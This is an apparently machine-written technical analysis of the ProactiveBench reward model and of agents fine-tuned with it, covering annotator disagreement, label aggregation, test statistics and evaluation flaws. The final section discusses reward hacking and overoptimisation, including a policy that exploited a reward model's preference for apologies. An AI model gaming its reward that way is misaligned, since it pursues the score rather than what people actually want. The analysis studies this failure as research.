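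Annotators often disagree in the data used to train chat reward models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two collections of pairwise comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. With ties and slight preferences excluded, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. When the researchers read samples of these disagreements, they found that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. Errors in the responses contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 24% in the HelpSteer2 sample.

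Reward models trained on the majority choice favoured one response about as strongly on divisive pairs as on pairs where people agreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the strength of a model's preference could identify the divisive pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MultiPref, the majority-trained model scored 0.46, and the same kind of model trained on every individual vote scored 0.44. Training on individual votes lowered average confidence in clear favourites from 0.79 to 0.67, so the model was less confident in general but no better at identifying divisive pairs. A model that predicted both an average reward and a variance scored 0.62 at identifying them and was just as accurate at picking the preferred response.

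These were comparisons of chat responses, where people's judgments depend heavily on matters of taste such as length. People may disagree less about offers of help, and the ProactiveBench agreement ratio is some evidence of this. But three computer science students probably have more similar tastes than the people who would use such an agent.

### Alternatives to the majority vote

A *soft label* keeps the share of votes. A 2–1 vote in favour becomes 0.67 instead of 1, and the same cross-entropy loss works with either value. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared both kinds of label on images that many people had classified. The models were almost equally accurate, at 85.7% with majority votes and 86.9% with soft labels, but their confidence differed much more. Their average loss, measured against the spread of human votes, was 0.73 with majority votes and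 0.51 with soft labels.

With three annotators, a soft label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so it is a rough estimate of the share of people who would accept. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a better way to use small numbers of votes. They trained the model on one person's vote for each image, switching to another person's vote on the next pass through the data. With five votes per image, this gave a loss of 0.565, against 0.586 for soft labels. The difference is small and comes from five runs, but the method is easy to apply to three votes.

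Soft labels may matter most for borderline cases. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a step unstated, which annotators often disagree about. Majority voting labeled many of these implicit arguments "none". With soft labels, the share of them that a model detected rose from 0.608 to 0.706, although the training objective also changed. A similar case in ProactiveBench would be an offer that one annotator in three wants, which the majority vote records as a rejection.

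*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares majority voting mathematically with training on every vote. It finds that using every vote gives better estimates if the model's form fits the data, but that majority labels are more robust if it doesn't, though the model learns more slowly from them. In the paper's experiments, majority labels also led to poorly calibrated predictions, meaning that the predicted probabilities didn't match how often the labels occurred. Good calibration matters for an agent that makes an offer only when the predicted probability of acceptance is above a threshold.

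Dawid–Skene weighting, which dates from 1979, addresses unequal annotators. It estimates how often each annotator accepts proposals that deserve it and how often they accept ones that don't. A typical version starts from the majority votes, calculates each annotator's error rates against them, uses those rates to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, and repeats until the numbers settle. Suppose an annotator who is right 95% of the time accepts a proposal, and two who are right 70% of the time reject it. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of "accept" are

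$$\frac{0.95}{0.05} \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.7}\right)^2 \approx 3.5,$$

or 78%, so the method overrules the majority.

Dawid–Skene works well when each item has a correct label. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), it recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more when no annotator was adversarial. But when labels reflect taste, the method can treat an unusual preference as unreliability and give that annotator less weight.

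Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of this method to chat preferences. They also gave pairs less weight in training when reliable annotators disagreed, so that a 3–2 vote no longer counted as much as a 5–0 vote. Under their estimates, 29% of the MultiPref pairs were ties, compared with 12% under plain voting, and they left these ties out. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they then trained with DPO had a win rate of 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 43.7% after plain voting. More than half of this gain remained when all pairs had equal weight. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the win rate was slightly lower than after plain voting, at 77.1% compared with 78.2%.

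Dawid–Skene needs many verdicts from each annotator and a record of who cast each vote. Huang and colleagues found some very low reliability scores in MultiPref and traced most of them to people who had labelled only a few pairs. The published ProactiveBench example lists three votes without identifying the annotators, which is enough for soft labels but not for Dawid–Skene. HelpSteer2 also lacks annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues used each vote's position in the list as a stand-in. This works only if the positions reflect consistent differences between annotators.

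Developers can also train a model to predict each annotator's labels separately, usually with a shared core and one small output layer per person. The model then learns how annotators' tastes differ, and an assistant could in principle use this to adapt to its user. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested this approach and soft labels on detecting sexism in Arabic comments. Both changed which comments the models and annotators agreed on more than they improved overall agreement.

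## The reward model trained on the ProactiveBench labels

Lu and colleagues used the majority labels to fine-tune LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,640 of the 1,760 entries and kept the other 120 for testing. The resulting reward model takes the record of events and one proposal as input and generates a response as if it were the user, with a short first-person reason followed by the word "accepted" or "rejected".

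### Reasons written by GPT-4o

Lu and colleagues prompt the model to accept only valuable tasks, so that the assistant interrupts as little as possible. GPT-4o wrote the reasons in the training examples to explain the annotators' verdicts.

In one published output, the reward model accepts the agent's silence toward the user who searched for remote working software. Its explanation, nearly 100 words long, is that the user is busy browsing, has shown no need for help, and might find a new task disruptive. But a proactive agent is meant to help people who haven't asked, and the same explanation would fit almost any silence, including the one in the Katla entry, where all three annotators wanted help.

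The reason also takes up most of the training. A model that learns to write text normally has a loss with one term for each token (a word or part of a word):

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid \text{record, proposal}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the reason and the verdict. With a reason of 100 words, the verdict accounts for about one in a hundred terms in the loss, unless the developer gives it extra weight. The other terms train the model to imitate GPT-4o's wording. In a reward model that outputs a score, the whole loss depends on the verdict.

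According to the version of the paper published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, the reward model was trained for five epochs (passes through the training data), with 32 entries per update and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Training took about 260 updates and 1.5 hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The preprint gives three epochs and a shorter warm-up, the phase in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Both versions report identical test results, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong.

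Training for five epochs would be unusual. Developers have mostly trained reward models for a single epoch to avoid overfitting, where a model learns details of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. But a second pass through the data can help. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 18 combinations of base model and data, and in eight of them the best model had trained for two epochs.

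### A fixed verdict or an adjustable score

A developer can choose how cautious a reward model is by setting a threshold if the model outputs a numerical score, but not if it only writes "accepted" or "rejected". Saunders and colleagues, for example, set the Blocker's threshold for blocking an action low to make it more cautious.

*SeekJudge* (2026) shows the benefit of an adjustable threshold. SeekJudge is a reward model that scores the work of computer-using agents, and its developers compared it with judges that only answer yes or no, including one called CUAJudge. On a benchmark of web tasks, they set SeekJudge's threshold so that it wrongly accepted failures as often as CUAJudge did. SeekJudge then recognised 70% of the successful attempts, compared with 54% for CUAJudge. Part of this gap may reflect a better model. But the threshold also lets a developer choose a different balance between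 accepting failures and missing successes for each use, which CUAJudge does not allow.

Counting votes can partly make up for a missing threshold. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six judging methods decide whether phone agents had completed their tasks. Requiring at least three "yes" votes gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall. Requiring five raised precision to 95.1% but cut recall to 67.4%. A developer could similarly have the ProactiveBench model write several reasons and verdicts for the same proposal, then count the verdicts.

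### The test on 120 entries

Lu and colleagues compared their reward model with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two LLaMA models that had not been trained on the labels, and reported how often each model agreed with the majority label in four categories. Every percentage is a multiple of one thirtieth (for example, GPT-4o's 3.33% is 1 out of 30), and the test has 120 entries, so each category must contain 30. The table converts the published percentages into the number of proposals each model accepted.

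| Category | Human label | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3.1-70B | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted offer | Accept | 30 | 26 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| Unneeded offer | Reject | 30 | 20 | 26 | 28 | 0 |
| Correct silence | Accept | 30 | 17 | 9 | 25 | 26 |
| Missed need | Reject | 29 | 13 | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| *Correct verdicts out of 120* | | 61 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 110 |
| *F1 score, rounded* | | 67.0% | 63.2% | 58.5% | 67.5% | 91.8% |

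Adding up the last column gives the reward model's confusion matrix, which sorts its verdicts by whether people agreed with them.

| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model accepted | 56 | 6 |
| Reward model rejected | 4 | 54 |

Precision is therefore 56 out of 62, or 90.32%, and recall is 56 out of 60, or 93.33%. The F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 56}{2 \times 56 + 6 + 4} = \frac{112}{122} \approx 91.80\%,$$

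which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the published scores of the other four models.

GPT-4o accepted 119 of the 120 proposals. Its F1 score was 67.04%, barely above the 66.67% that a program would score by accepting everything. Accuracy shows the weakness more clearly, because GPT-4o was right on only 61 entries, about as many as random guessing would get. Lu and colleagues observed that the untrained models tended to accept any help, even when it was very abstract or unrelated to what the user was doing.

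LLaMA-3.1-8B had a different bias. It usually rejected silence, whether the user needed help (24 of 30 cases) or not (21 of 30). It is the most informative comparison because Lu and colleagues fine-tuned it to make their reward model. Training on the labels raised its correct verdicts from 66 to 110. All four comparison models date from 2024, and a current model might need the labels less.

### How far the result reaches

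Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, but some can be calculated from the counts in the published table. The reward model gave 110 correct verdicts out of 120, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 95%. That is far above the 58% scored by GPT-4o-mini, the most accurate of the other models. The reward model's accuracy equals the annotators' agreement ratio, but the paper doesn't define that ratio, so the match doesn't establish that the model is as reliable as a person.

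The reward model judged all 30 unneeded offers correctly, but a test this small can't rule out an error rate of nearly 10%. A model that wrongly accepted 9.5% of such offers on average would still get all 30 right about one time in twenty.

How much this would matter depends on the share of offers that users want. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 offers and users want 200 of them. If the reward model accepts all 200 and 9.5% of the 800 unwanted offers, it accepts 276 offers, of which 76, or about 28%, are unwanted. If users wanted half of the offers, only about 9% of the accepted offers would be unwanted at the same error rate.

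The test set probably doesn't have the mix of cases that an agent would meet in use. Lu and colleagues describe the split into training and test entries as random, but the test set has exactly 30 entries in each of the four categories. Even if the categories were equally common, a random draw would produce that result less than once in a thousand attempts, so the researchers probably balanced the test set on purpose. Balancing makes the categories easy to compare, but the precision of 90.32% then applies only to this mix.

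The split between training and test data may also have made the test easier. Lu and colleagues split the data by entry, but the annotators judged five proposals at a time, so several entries can share the same events. Unless the researchers kept these entries together, some test entries may be nearly identical to training entries. Testing the model on people whose activity is not in the training data would show how much this matters.

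The reward model made ten errors on the 120 entries, all on entries where the agent stayed silent. It judged 50 of the 60 silences correctly, or 83%, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 91%. If the errors had fallen at random across the 120 entries, the chance of all ten landing on silences would have been about 1 in 1,500.

This weakness could matter a lot in practice, because people don't need help most of the time. Suppose an agent stays silent at 1,000 moments and the user needs help at 100 of them. At the error rates in the test, the reward model would reject the silence at 80 of those 100 moments, but also at 120 of the 900 when silence was correct. So 120 of its 200 rejections would be wrong, and an agent trained on them could learn to speak up when it should stay silent.

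### The missing category

None of the four categories covers a wrong offer to someone who needs help. For example, John suggests a meeting, the user wants help scheduling it, and the agent offers to translate the email. Here $N_t = 1$ and the user rejects the offer. Lu and colleagues define a wanted offer as one the user accepts when $N_t = 1$, and an unneeded offer as one made when $N_t = 0$, so this case fits neither definition.

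Such cases should be common in the labels, because when annotators tick two of five proposals, the other three are rejected offers to a user who needs help. The training set may well contain many of them, unless Lu and colleagues labeled every rejected offer "unneeded" even when the user needed help, which would contradict their definition.

As the categories stand, a model could judge every offer in the test correctly without reading it, by working out from the events whether the user needed help and accepting the offer only if so. The reward model probably also used the wording of the offers. It judged all 60 offers correctly but misjudged the user's need in 10 of the 60 silences. With the same error rate on offers, it would have had almost no chance of getting them all right, though the events in those entries may have been much easier to interpret. The useful clue in the wording may have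 been whether an offer suited the situation, or just whether it was vague.

This gap affects how well the reward model can evaluate agents. Lu and colleagues count every rejected offer as a false positive when they score an agent, including a wrong offer to someone who needs help. The agent's score therefore depends partly on a kind of judgment that the reward model's own test doesn't measure.

### Does higher accuracy produce better agents?

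A reward model's test accuracy is most useful to a developer if it predicts how good an agent will be after training. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that test accuracy predicts this well for some uses and poorly for others.

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling, with each model choosing the best of 16 answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. The models' accuracy on the RewardBench 2 test correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they chose.

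Test scores correlated less strongly with results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chat model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm. The weakest reward models led to weaker chat models, but those with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similar results. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the chat model or were trained on different prompts. Lu and colleagues used their reward model to judge proposals while generating training data, which is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO, so the stronger best-of-N correlation is probably the better guide to their case.

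*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports an even weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the language model trained with it. Across four language models, each trained with 13 reward models, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study measured improvement with another reward model instead of human judges, but the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the answers.

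Their explanation is that some errors do little harm. A wrong verdict on an offer that the agent almost never makes has hardly any effect on training. An error can even help if it keeps the agent from getting stuck on a mediocre output. In one simulation, the best output had a reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all others had −1. When the mediocre output was much more likely at the start, training first made it nearly certain and then stalled. Wrongly lowering its reward to −1 led the model to the best output much sooner. Similarly, if an agent usually offers to remind the user about John's email, a reward model that wrongly rejects reminders could lead it to offer to schedule the meeting, which is better.

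*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examines why more accurate reward models don't always produce stronger language models. According to Malik and colleagues, it identifies the variance of the scores as another factor besides accuracy. If an agent drafts eight proposals for one situation and the reward model accepts all of them, none scores above average, so reinforcement learning gives no preference to any of them. This happens easily with yes-or-no verdicts, even when all eight verdicts are correct.

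A test may better predict how well a reward model will work in training if it resembles that use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) measures how well reward models account for individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with results from both best-of-N sampling and PPO than those of other benchmarks. This would be a reason to test the ProactiveBench reward model on proposals from the agent being trained, including offers of the wrong help to people who need help.

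The closest evidence on agents comes from Wang, Gu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train a phone agent with 7 billion parameters. Each reward was a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had completed its task, given by either the benchmark's built-in rule-based checker or one of three language models. The table compares these verdicts with human labels and gives each trained agent's highest success rate during training.

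| Source of verdicts | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Agent's success on easy tasks | Agent's success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

More accurate verdicts went with better agents, but there were only four cases. The built-in checker also had an advantage because the researchers used it to score the finished agents. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted fewer failures, and the agent trained with it did slightly better. That fits the idea that false accepts do more damage than false rejects because they reward the agent for failing. However, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, and Wang, Gu and colleagues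 call the result only suggestive.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A reward model that explains its verdicts can reach the right one for poor reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, compared advertisements with a 100-character limit. Both chose the one people preferred. o3 based its choice on the actual lengths, while o3-mini cited a heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, and praised the emoji.

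The researchers then trained two reward models. The first earned a reward for every correct verdict, and the second only to the extent that its reasons also matched those of human experts. Their verdicts were about equally accurate during training, but the second model's were more accurate on two harder benchmarks. On a creative writing test, the chat model trained with the first reward model scored 62.0%, compared with 69.1% for the one trained with the second. On difficult requests the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, a gap within the margin of error.

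This experiment cannot be repeated on ProactiveBench because it has no human-written reasons. GPT-4o wrote the dataset's explanations to fit verdicts that people had already given, and when it judged the test entries itself, it agreed with only one of the 60 rejections. Many of the reasons for rejection that the reward model learned to imitate are therefore probably justifications for verdicts that GPT-4o would not have reached on its own.

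## Fine-tuning 7B and 8B agents with the ProactiveBench reward model

Human annotators judged only 1,760 entries. To get more training data, Lu and colleagues built a simulation in which the reward model responds in place of the user. They then fine-tuned two small open models on the resulting data, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had also used to make the reward model.

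### A simulated user at a simulated computer

The simulation works in a loop:

1. GPT-4o invents a job for a simulated user in coding, writing or daily life, starting from examples that annotators supplied. It adds the programs and tools that the job involves.
2. GPT-4o writes what the user does next, and the simulated environment turns this into detailed events, one at a time. Events based on the real recordings serve as models. After each event, GPT-4o updates the state of the simulated programs.
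3. The agent adds the event to its memory and drafts a proposal or decides to stay silent. It can get feedback on the draft before settling on a final version.
4. The reward model accepts or rejects the proposal.
5. If the reward model accepts, the agent carries out the task with simulated tools, and each of its actions creates another event. If the reward model rejects, the environment just generates the next events.

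In the example of John's email, the environment would generate the email, the agent would offer to schedule the meeting, and the reward model would accept. The agent would then add the meeting to a simulated calendar, after which a second offer to schedule it would be a nuisance. Because the agent carries out accepted tasks, the situations it faces later depend on its earlier offers, and a wrong verdict from the reward model affects the rest of the scenario.

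The simulation produced 6,790 events in 136 scenarios, divided almost evenly between coding, writing and daily life. Human judgments affected this data only through the reward model.

### Supervised fine-tuning on filtered proposals

Yaxi Lu, replying to a question on the project's GitHub page (Cho, 2025, *Question regarding training schemes*), said that the agents were trained with basic supervised fine-tuning. They learned to reproduce the outputs that passed the reward model's filter. Each output contains the user's presumed purpose, the agent's reasoning, the proposal (or none) and a message to the user. Lu and colleagues write their goal as maximising the expected label, $\mathbb{E}[R_t]$, which looks like the objective of reinforcement learning, but Lu explained that the formula describes how the reward model filters responses.

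In reinforcement learning, the reward model would have scored new proposals throughout training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes reward hacking and unstable training central concerns. In ProactiveBench, the data set stays fixed, and the reward model never scores the partly trained agent's proposals. Every example also counts equally, whether the reward model would have accepted it nine times out of ten or only barely.

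Filtering also discards information about bad proposals. If the agent offers to translate an English email for an English-speaking user, the reward model rejects the offer and the example is left out of the training data. Training then makes other offers more likely, but the agent doesn't learn that this one was bad. Yaxi Lu explained that preference training needs paired responses, which were hard to obtain. KTO, also from 2024, doesn't need pairs and could have used the rejected proposals.

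The training ran for three epochs, or about 640 updates, and took two hours on eight A100 graphics processors. The paper doesn't report how often the agent stays silent in the training examples, although this probably affects how often it stays silent after training.

### Better offers but hardly more silence

For the test, each agent made one proposal per event and the reward model judged it. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of Qwen2-7B from 60.74% to 66.47% and that of LLaMA-3.1-8B from 55.06% to 66.25%. GPT-4o scored 64.60%. (The running text of the preprint by Lu and colleagues has other figures, including a rise from 44.78% to 61.74% for LLaMA, which disagree with its own results table.)

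The table shows how many offers and silences the reward model accepted, calculated from the published percentages. The counts assume 227 test events, the number given on the repository's evaluation page, also titled *ProactiveBench*. The paper gives 233, but no whole number out of 233 rounds to the tuned Qwen2 model's accuracy of 50.66%, while 115 out of 227 does.

| Agent | Accepted offers | Rejected offers | Correct silences | Missed needs | F1 score |
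|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 94 | 66 | 31.65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93 | 112 | 20 | 2 | 62.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79 | 145 | 3 | 0 | 52.15% |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 9 | 2 | 64.60% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87 | 141 | 4 | 1 | 55.06% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, tuned | 105 | 106 | 15 | 1 | 66.25% |
| Qwen2-7B | 99 | 126 | 0 | 2 | 60.74% |
| Qwen2-7B, tuned | 111 | 112 | 4 | 0 | 66.47% |

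All rows add up to 227 events except the untuned LLaMA model's, which fits only a total of 233. Lu and colleagues therefore seem to have tested LLaMA on slightly different sets of events before and after tuning. This difference can't explain the improvement, because even if the six extra events were all rejected offers, removing them would raise the untuned model's F1 score only to about 56%.

The tuned Qwen2 model made an offer at 223 of 227 events, compared with 225 before tuning. It gained twelve accepted offers but only four correct silences. The tuned LLaMA model stayed silent 16 times, and the reward model classified 15 of these silences as correct, so the LLaMA model learned to hold back at some events. In one of the paper's examples, a user opens a code editor and does nothing else. GPT-4o-mini offers a quick-start guide, while the tuned LLaMA model stays silent. Both tuned agents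 still had half of their offers rejected, even though they were instructed to offer help only when necessary.

The F1 score gives agents little reason to hold back. An agent that misses no needs has a recall of 100%, so its F1 score depends only on its precision $p$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

With half of its offers accepted, such an agent scores 66.7%, even if it never stays silent.

Chance could also account for some of the gains. The share of Qwen2's offers that the reward model accepted rose from 44.0% to 49.8%. If the two runs were independent samples, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. LLaMA's share rose from 38.2% to 49.8%, a difference that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Comparing the verdicts event by event would give a more precise answer. The tuned Qwen2 model's lead over GPT-4o, 49.8% to 48.1%, is too small to count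 as a real difference.

Accuracy, the share of all offers and silences that the reward model accepts, ranks the agents very differently from F1. Lu and colleagues set out to maximise accuracy, since $R_t$ covers both offers and silences. Claude 3 Sonnet has by far the lowest F1 score, but the reward model accepts 119 of its decisions, almost as many as the tuned LLaMA model's 120 and more than the tuned Qwen2 model's 115. Most of those 119 were silences, as the agent made only 67 offers.

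An agent that never made any offers might score even higher on accuracy. Claude 3 Sonnet stayed silent at 160 events, and the reward model approved 94 of those silences. If silence were also right at 27 of the other 67 events, a permanently silent agent would beat every agent in the table on accuracy, although its F1 score would be zero.

### Simulated and real training data

One possible reason tuning taught so little restraint is that the agents learned from a simulated user. In *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), real data were much more useful for learning when to help. The researchers recorded more than 500 hours of volunteers' computer use, taking a screenshot every second, and divided the recordings into 28,528 events. In about a quarter of these events, the volunteers were using an AI system such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, so the recordings show when people wanted help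 without anyone having to judge an offer.

An agent had to predict from the previous five minutes whether the user needed help. Moments when the user didn't need help resembled moments when they did, so the agent couldn't succeed just by detecting that the computer was idle. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 741 real examples and, separately, on 741 synthetic ones. The table gives their accuracy.

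| Model | No fine-tuning | Synthetic examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 62.1% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.5% |

Training on real examples also helped the agents identify what kind of help the user wanted. LLaMA's accuracy on this task was 42.1% after training on real examples and 34.8% after training on synthetic ones. Results were similar with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and so needs fewer computing resources.

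Tang and colleagues also compared the timing of real and simulated requests for help. They measured burstiness as

$$B = \frac{\sigma - \mu}{\sigma + \mu},$$

where $\mu$ is the average gap between requests and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly regular requests give $-1$, and requests at random times give about 0. People scored 0.787, which means that the standard deviation was more than eight times the average gap: they made many requests close together and then none for a long time. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether to ask for help, the score was only 0.166. An agent trained on such data would see requests spread too evenly over the day.

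The comparison has two limits. The real training examples came from the same collection as the test, which gave them an advantage they might not have with other users. The synthetic examples followed a different recipe from ProactiveBench's, which bases its examples on real events and might work better. Still, the comparison used the same LLaMA model that Lu and colleagues tuned, and that model learned a lot about timing from 741 real examples.

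### Feedback on drafts made agents go quiet

Lu and colleagues also tried using the reward model without training the agents. Each agent drafted a proposal, received feedback from the reward model and wrote a final version, which the reward model then judged. The table gives the scores with and without feedback.

| Agent | False alarm ratio | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.85% → 44.74% | 49.78% → 57.61% | 64.60% → 56.00% |
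| GPT-4o-mini | 64.73% → 36.46% | 36.12% → 63.95% | 52.15% → 59.22% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61.84% → 57.41% | 39.06% → 47.64% | 55.06% → 54.81% |

False alarms fell for all three agents, and accuracy rose. But GPT-4o's F1 score dropped by almost nine points because it often went silent. The runs with feedback fit 233 events, and on these GPT-4o made about 63 accepted and 51 rejected offers. It stayed silent 119 times, compared with 11 times without feedback, and 48 of these silences were missed needs. (The paper's text describes LLaMA's F1 score as improving too, but its table shows a slight fall.)

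Writing the F1 score in terms of counts shows where GPT-4o lost points. With $a$ accepted offers, $r$ rejected offers and $m$ missed needs,

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + r + m}.$$

Replacing a rejected offer with silence lowers $r$ by one and raises $m$ by at most one, so it cannot lower the score. GPT-4o's score fell because it also made about 40 fewer offers that the reward model accepted. Lu and colleagues observed that models tend to stay silent once they receive feedback. The reward model is instructed to minimise interruptions, so its explanations may discourage the agent from making any offer when a better one would have been welcome.

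### Three offers give three chances

In another test, the agents could make up to three offers at once. The reward model judged each offer separately, and the set counted as accepted if the model accepted at least one. GPT-4o's F1 score rose from 64.60% to 77.72%, and its false alarm ratio fell from 51.85% to 36.44%.

Most of this improvement follows from the counting rule. If the reward model accepts each offer with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that it accepts at least one of three is

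$$1 - (1-p)^3.$$

For $p = 0.48$ this is 86%, although the individual offers are no better than before. The next table compares this prediction with the share of sets that the reward model accepted.

| Agent | One offer | Three offers, if independent | Three offers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35% | 73% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38% | 76% | 53% |

The observed shares are lower than predicted because the offers in a set are related. If the user needs nothing, the reward model should reject all three, and similar offers tend to be rejected together. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the prediction, so its extra offers were probably more varied or better suited to what the user was doing. Lu and colleagues found that LLaMA tended to offer help when the user's need was unclear, a problem that extra offers can't fix.

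The lower false alarm ratio is a misleading measure of annoyance. GPT-4o made offers at 225 events, and the reward model accepted at least one offer at 143 of them. If GPT-4o made three offers each time and the reward model accepted exactly one at each of those 143 events, it rejected 532 of 675 offers, or 79%. The user would also read three offers per event instead of one.

Extra offers also give the reward model more chances to make a mistake. Its test on 120 entries can't rule out that it wrongly accepts 9.5% of unneeded offers. If it does and its errors are independent, it would wrongly accept at least one of three unneeded offers 26% of the time.

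Adding feedback to the three-offer setting made little difference to the two GPT models but raised LLaMA's F1 score from 69.10% to 74.76%. Without feedback, LLaMA made offers at all 233 events. With feedback, it correctly stayed silent at 37 events and missed only six needs, and the number of accepted sets fell from 123 to 117. This is the clearest case in which the reward model made an agent more selective without silencing it too often.

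### The same judge at every stage

The reward model that filtered the training data and gave the feedback also produced all of these scores. They measure how well an agent satisfies people only as far as the reward model's labels match the ones people would give.

On the project's main page, Lu and colleagues suggest using the reward model to filter an agent's messages before the user sees them. Suppose GPT-4o made the same offers as in the first test, and a filter removed the 112 that the reward model rejects. The remaining 104 would all count as accepted, so the false alarm ratio would be zero. The F1 score would be at least 64.6%, and up to 99% if the reward model accepted every silence that replaced a removed offer. Users might like this agent better, but the perfect false alarm ratio wouldn't be evidence of that, because the same model would have filtered the offers and scored them.

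Fine-tuning can cause a milder version of the same problem. The filter keeps some proposals that the reward model wrongly accepts, and the agent learns to make more like them. Suppose people would accept 40% of the offers from both a tuned and an untuned agent. The reward model correctly accepts all of these, but it also wrongly accepts 5% of the untuned agent's unwanted offers and 15% of the tuned agent's. It would accept 43% of the untuned agent's offers and 49% of the tuned agent's. If both agents always made an offer, their F1 scores would be 60% and 66%, a gap about as large as Qwen2's improvement, even though people would accept both agents' offers equally often.

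These error rates are invented, and the reported gains may well be partly or mostly genuine. The reward model agreed with the annotators on all 60 offers in its own test, but none of those offers came from agents trained on its verdicts, which are the agents most likely to exploit its errors. Comparisons with GPT-4o are especially doubtful because only the tuned agents learned from the reward model's verdicts. Much of this uncertainty would be resolved if people labeled a few hundred offers from the tuned and untuned agents without knowing which agent made each one.

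The test events are also less independent of the simulation than the paper suggests. Lu and colleagues describe all of them as real, but *Data Overview* says the test data mixes generated and manually collected data.

### Optimising harder against a fixed reward model

Reinforcement learning exploits a reward model's errors much more than filtering the data once does. Eventually, the reward model's score can keep rising while the true quality falls, which researchers call *overoptimisation*.

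Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

They measured the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score $R$, which starts at zero, followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

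$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. Their values differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N sampling and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

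For example, take best-of-N sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score peaks at $d = 2$, where it is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. The divergence for best-of-N sampling is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, so this peak corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. At $d = 3$, or about 22,000 outputs, the gold score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted those for up to 60,000.

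They attribute most of the decline to outputs that differ from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the reward model may learn to favor length, and the policy will then write longer answers than anyone wants. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and the reinforcement learning run collapsed.

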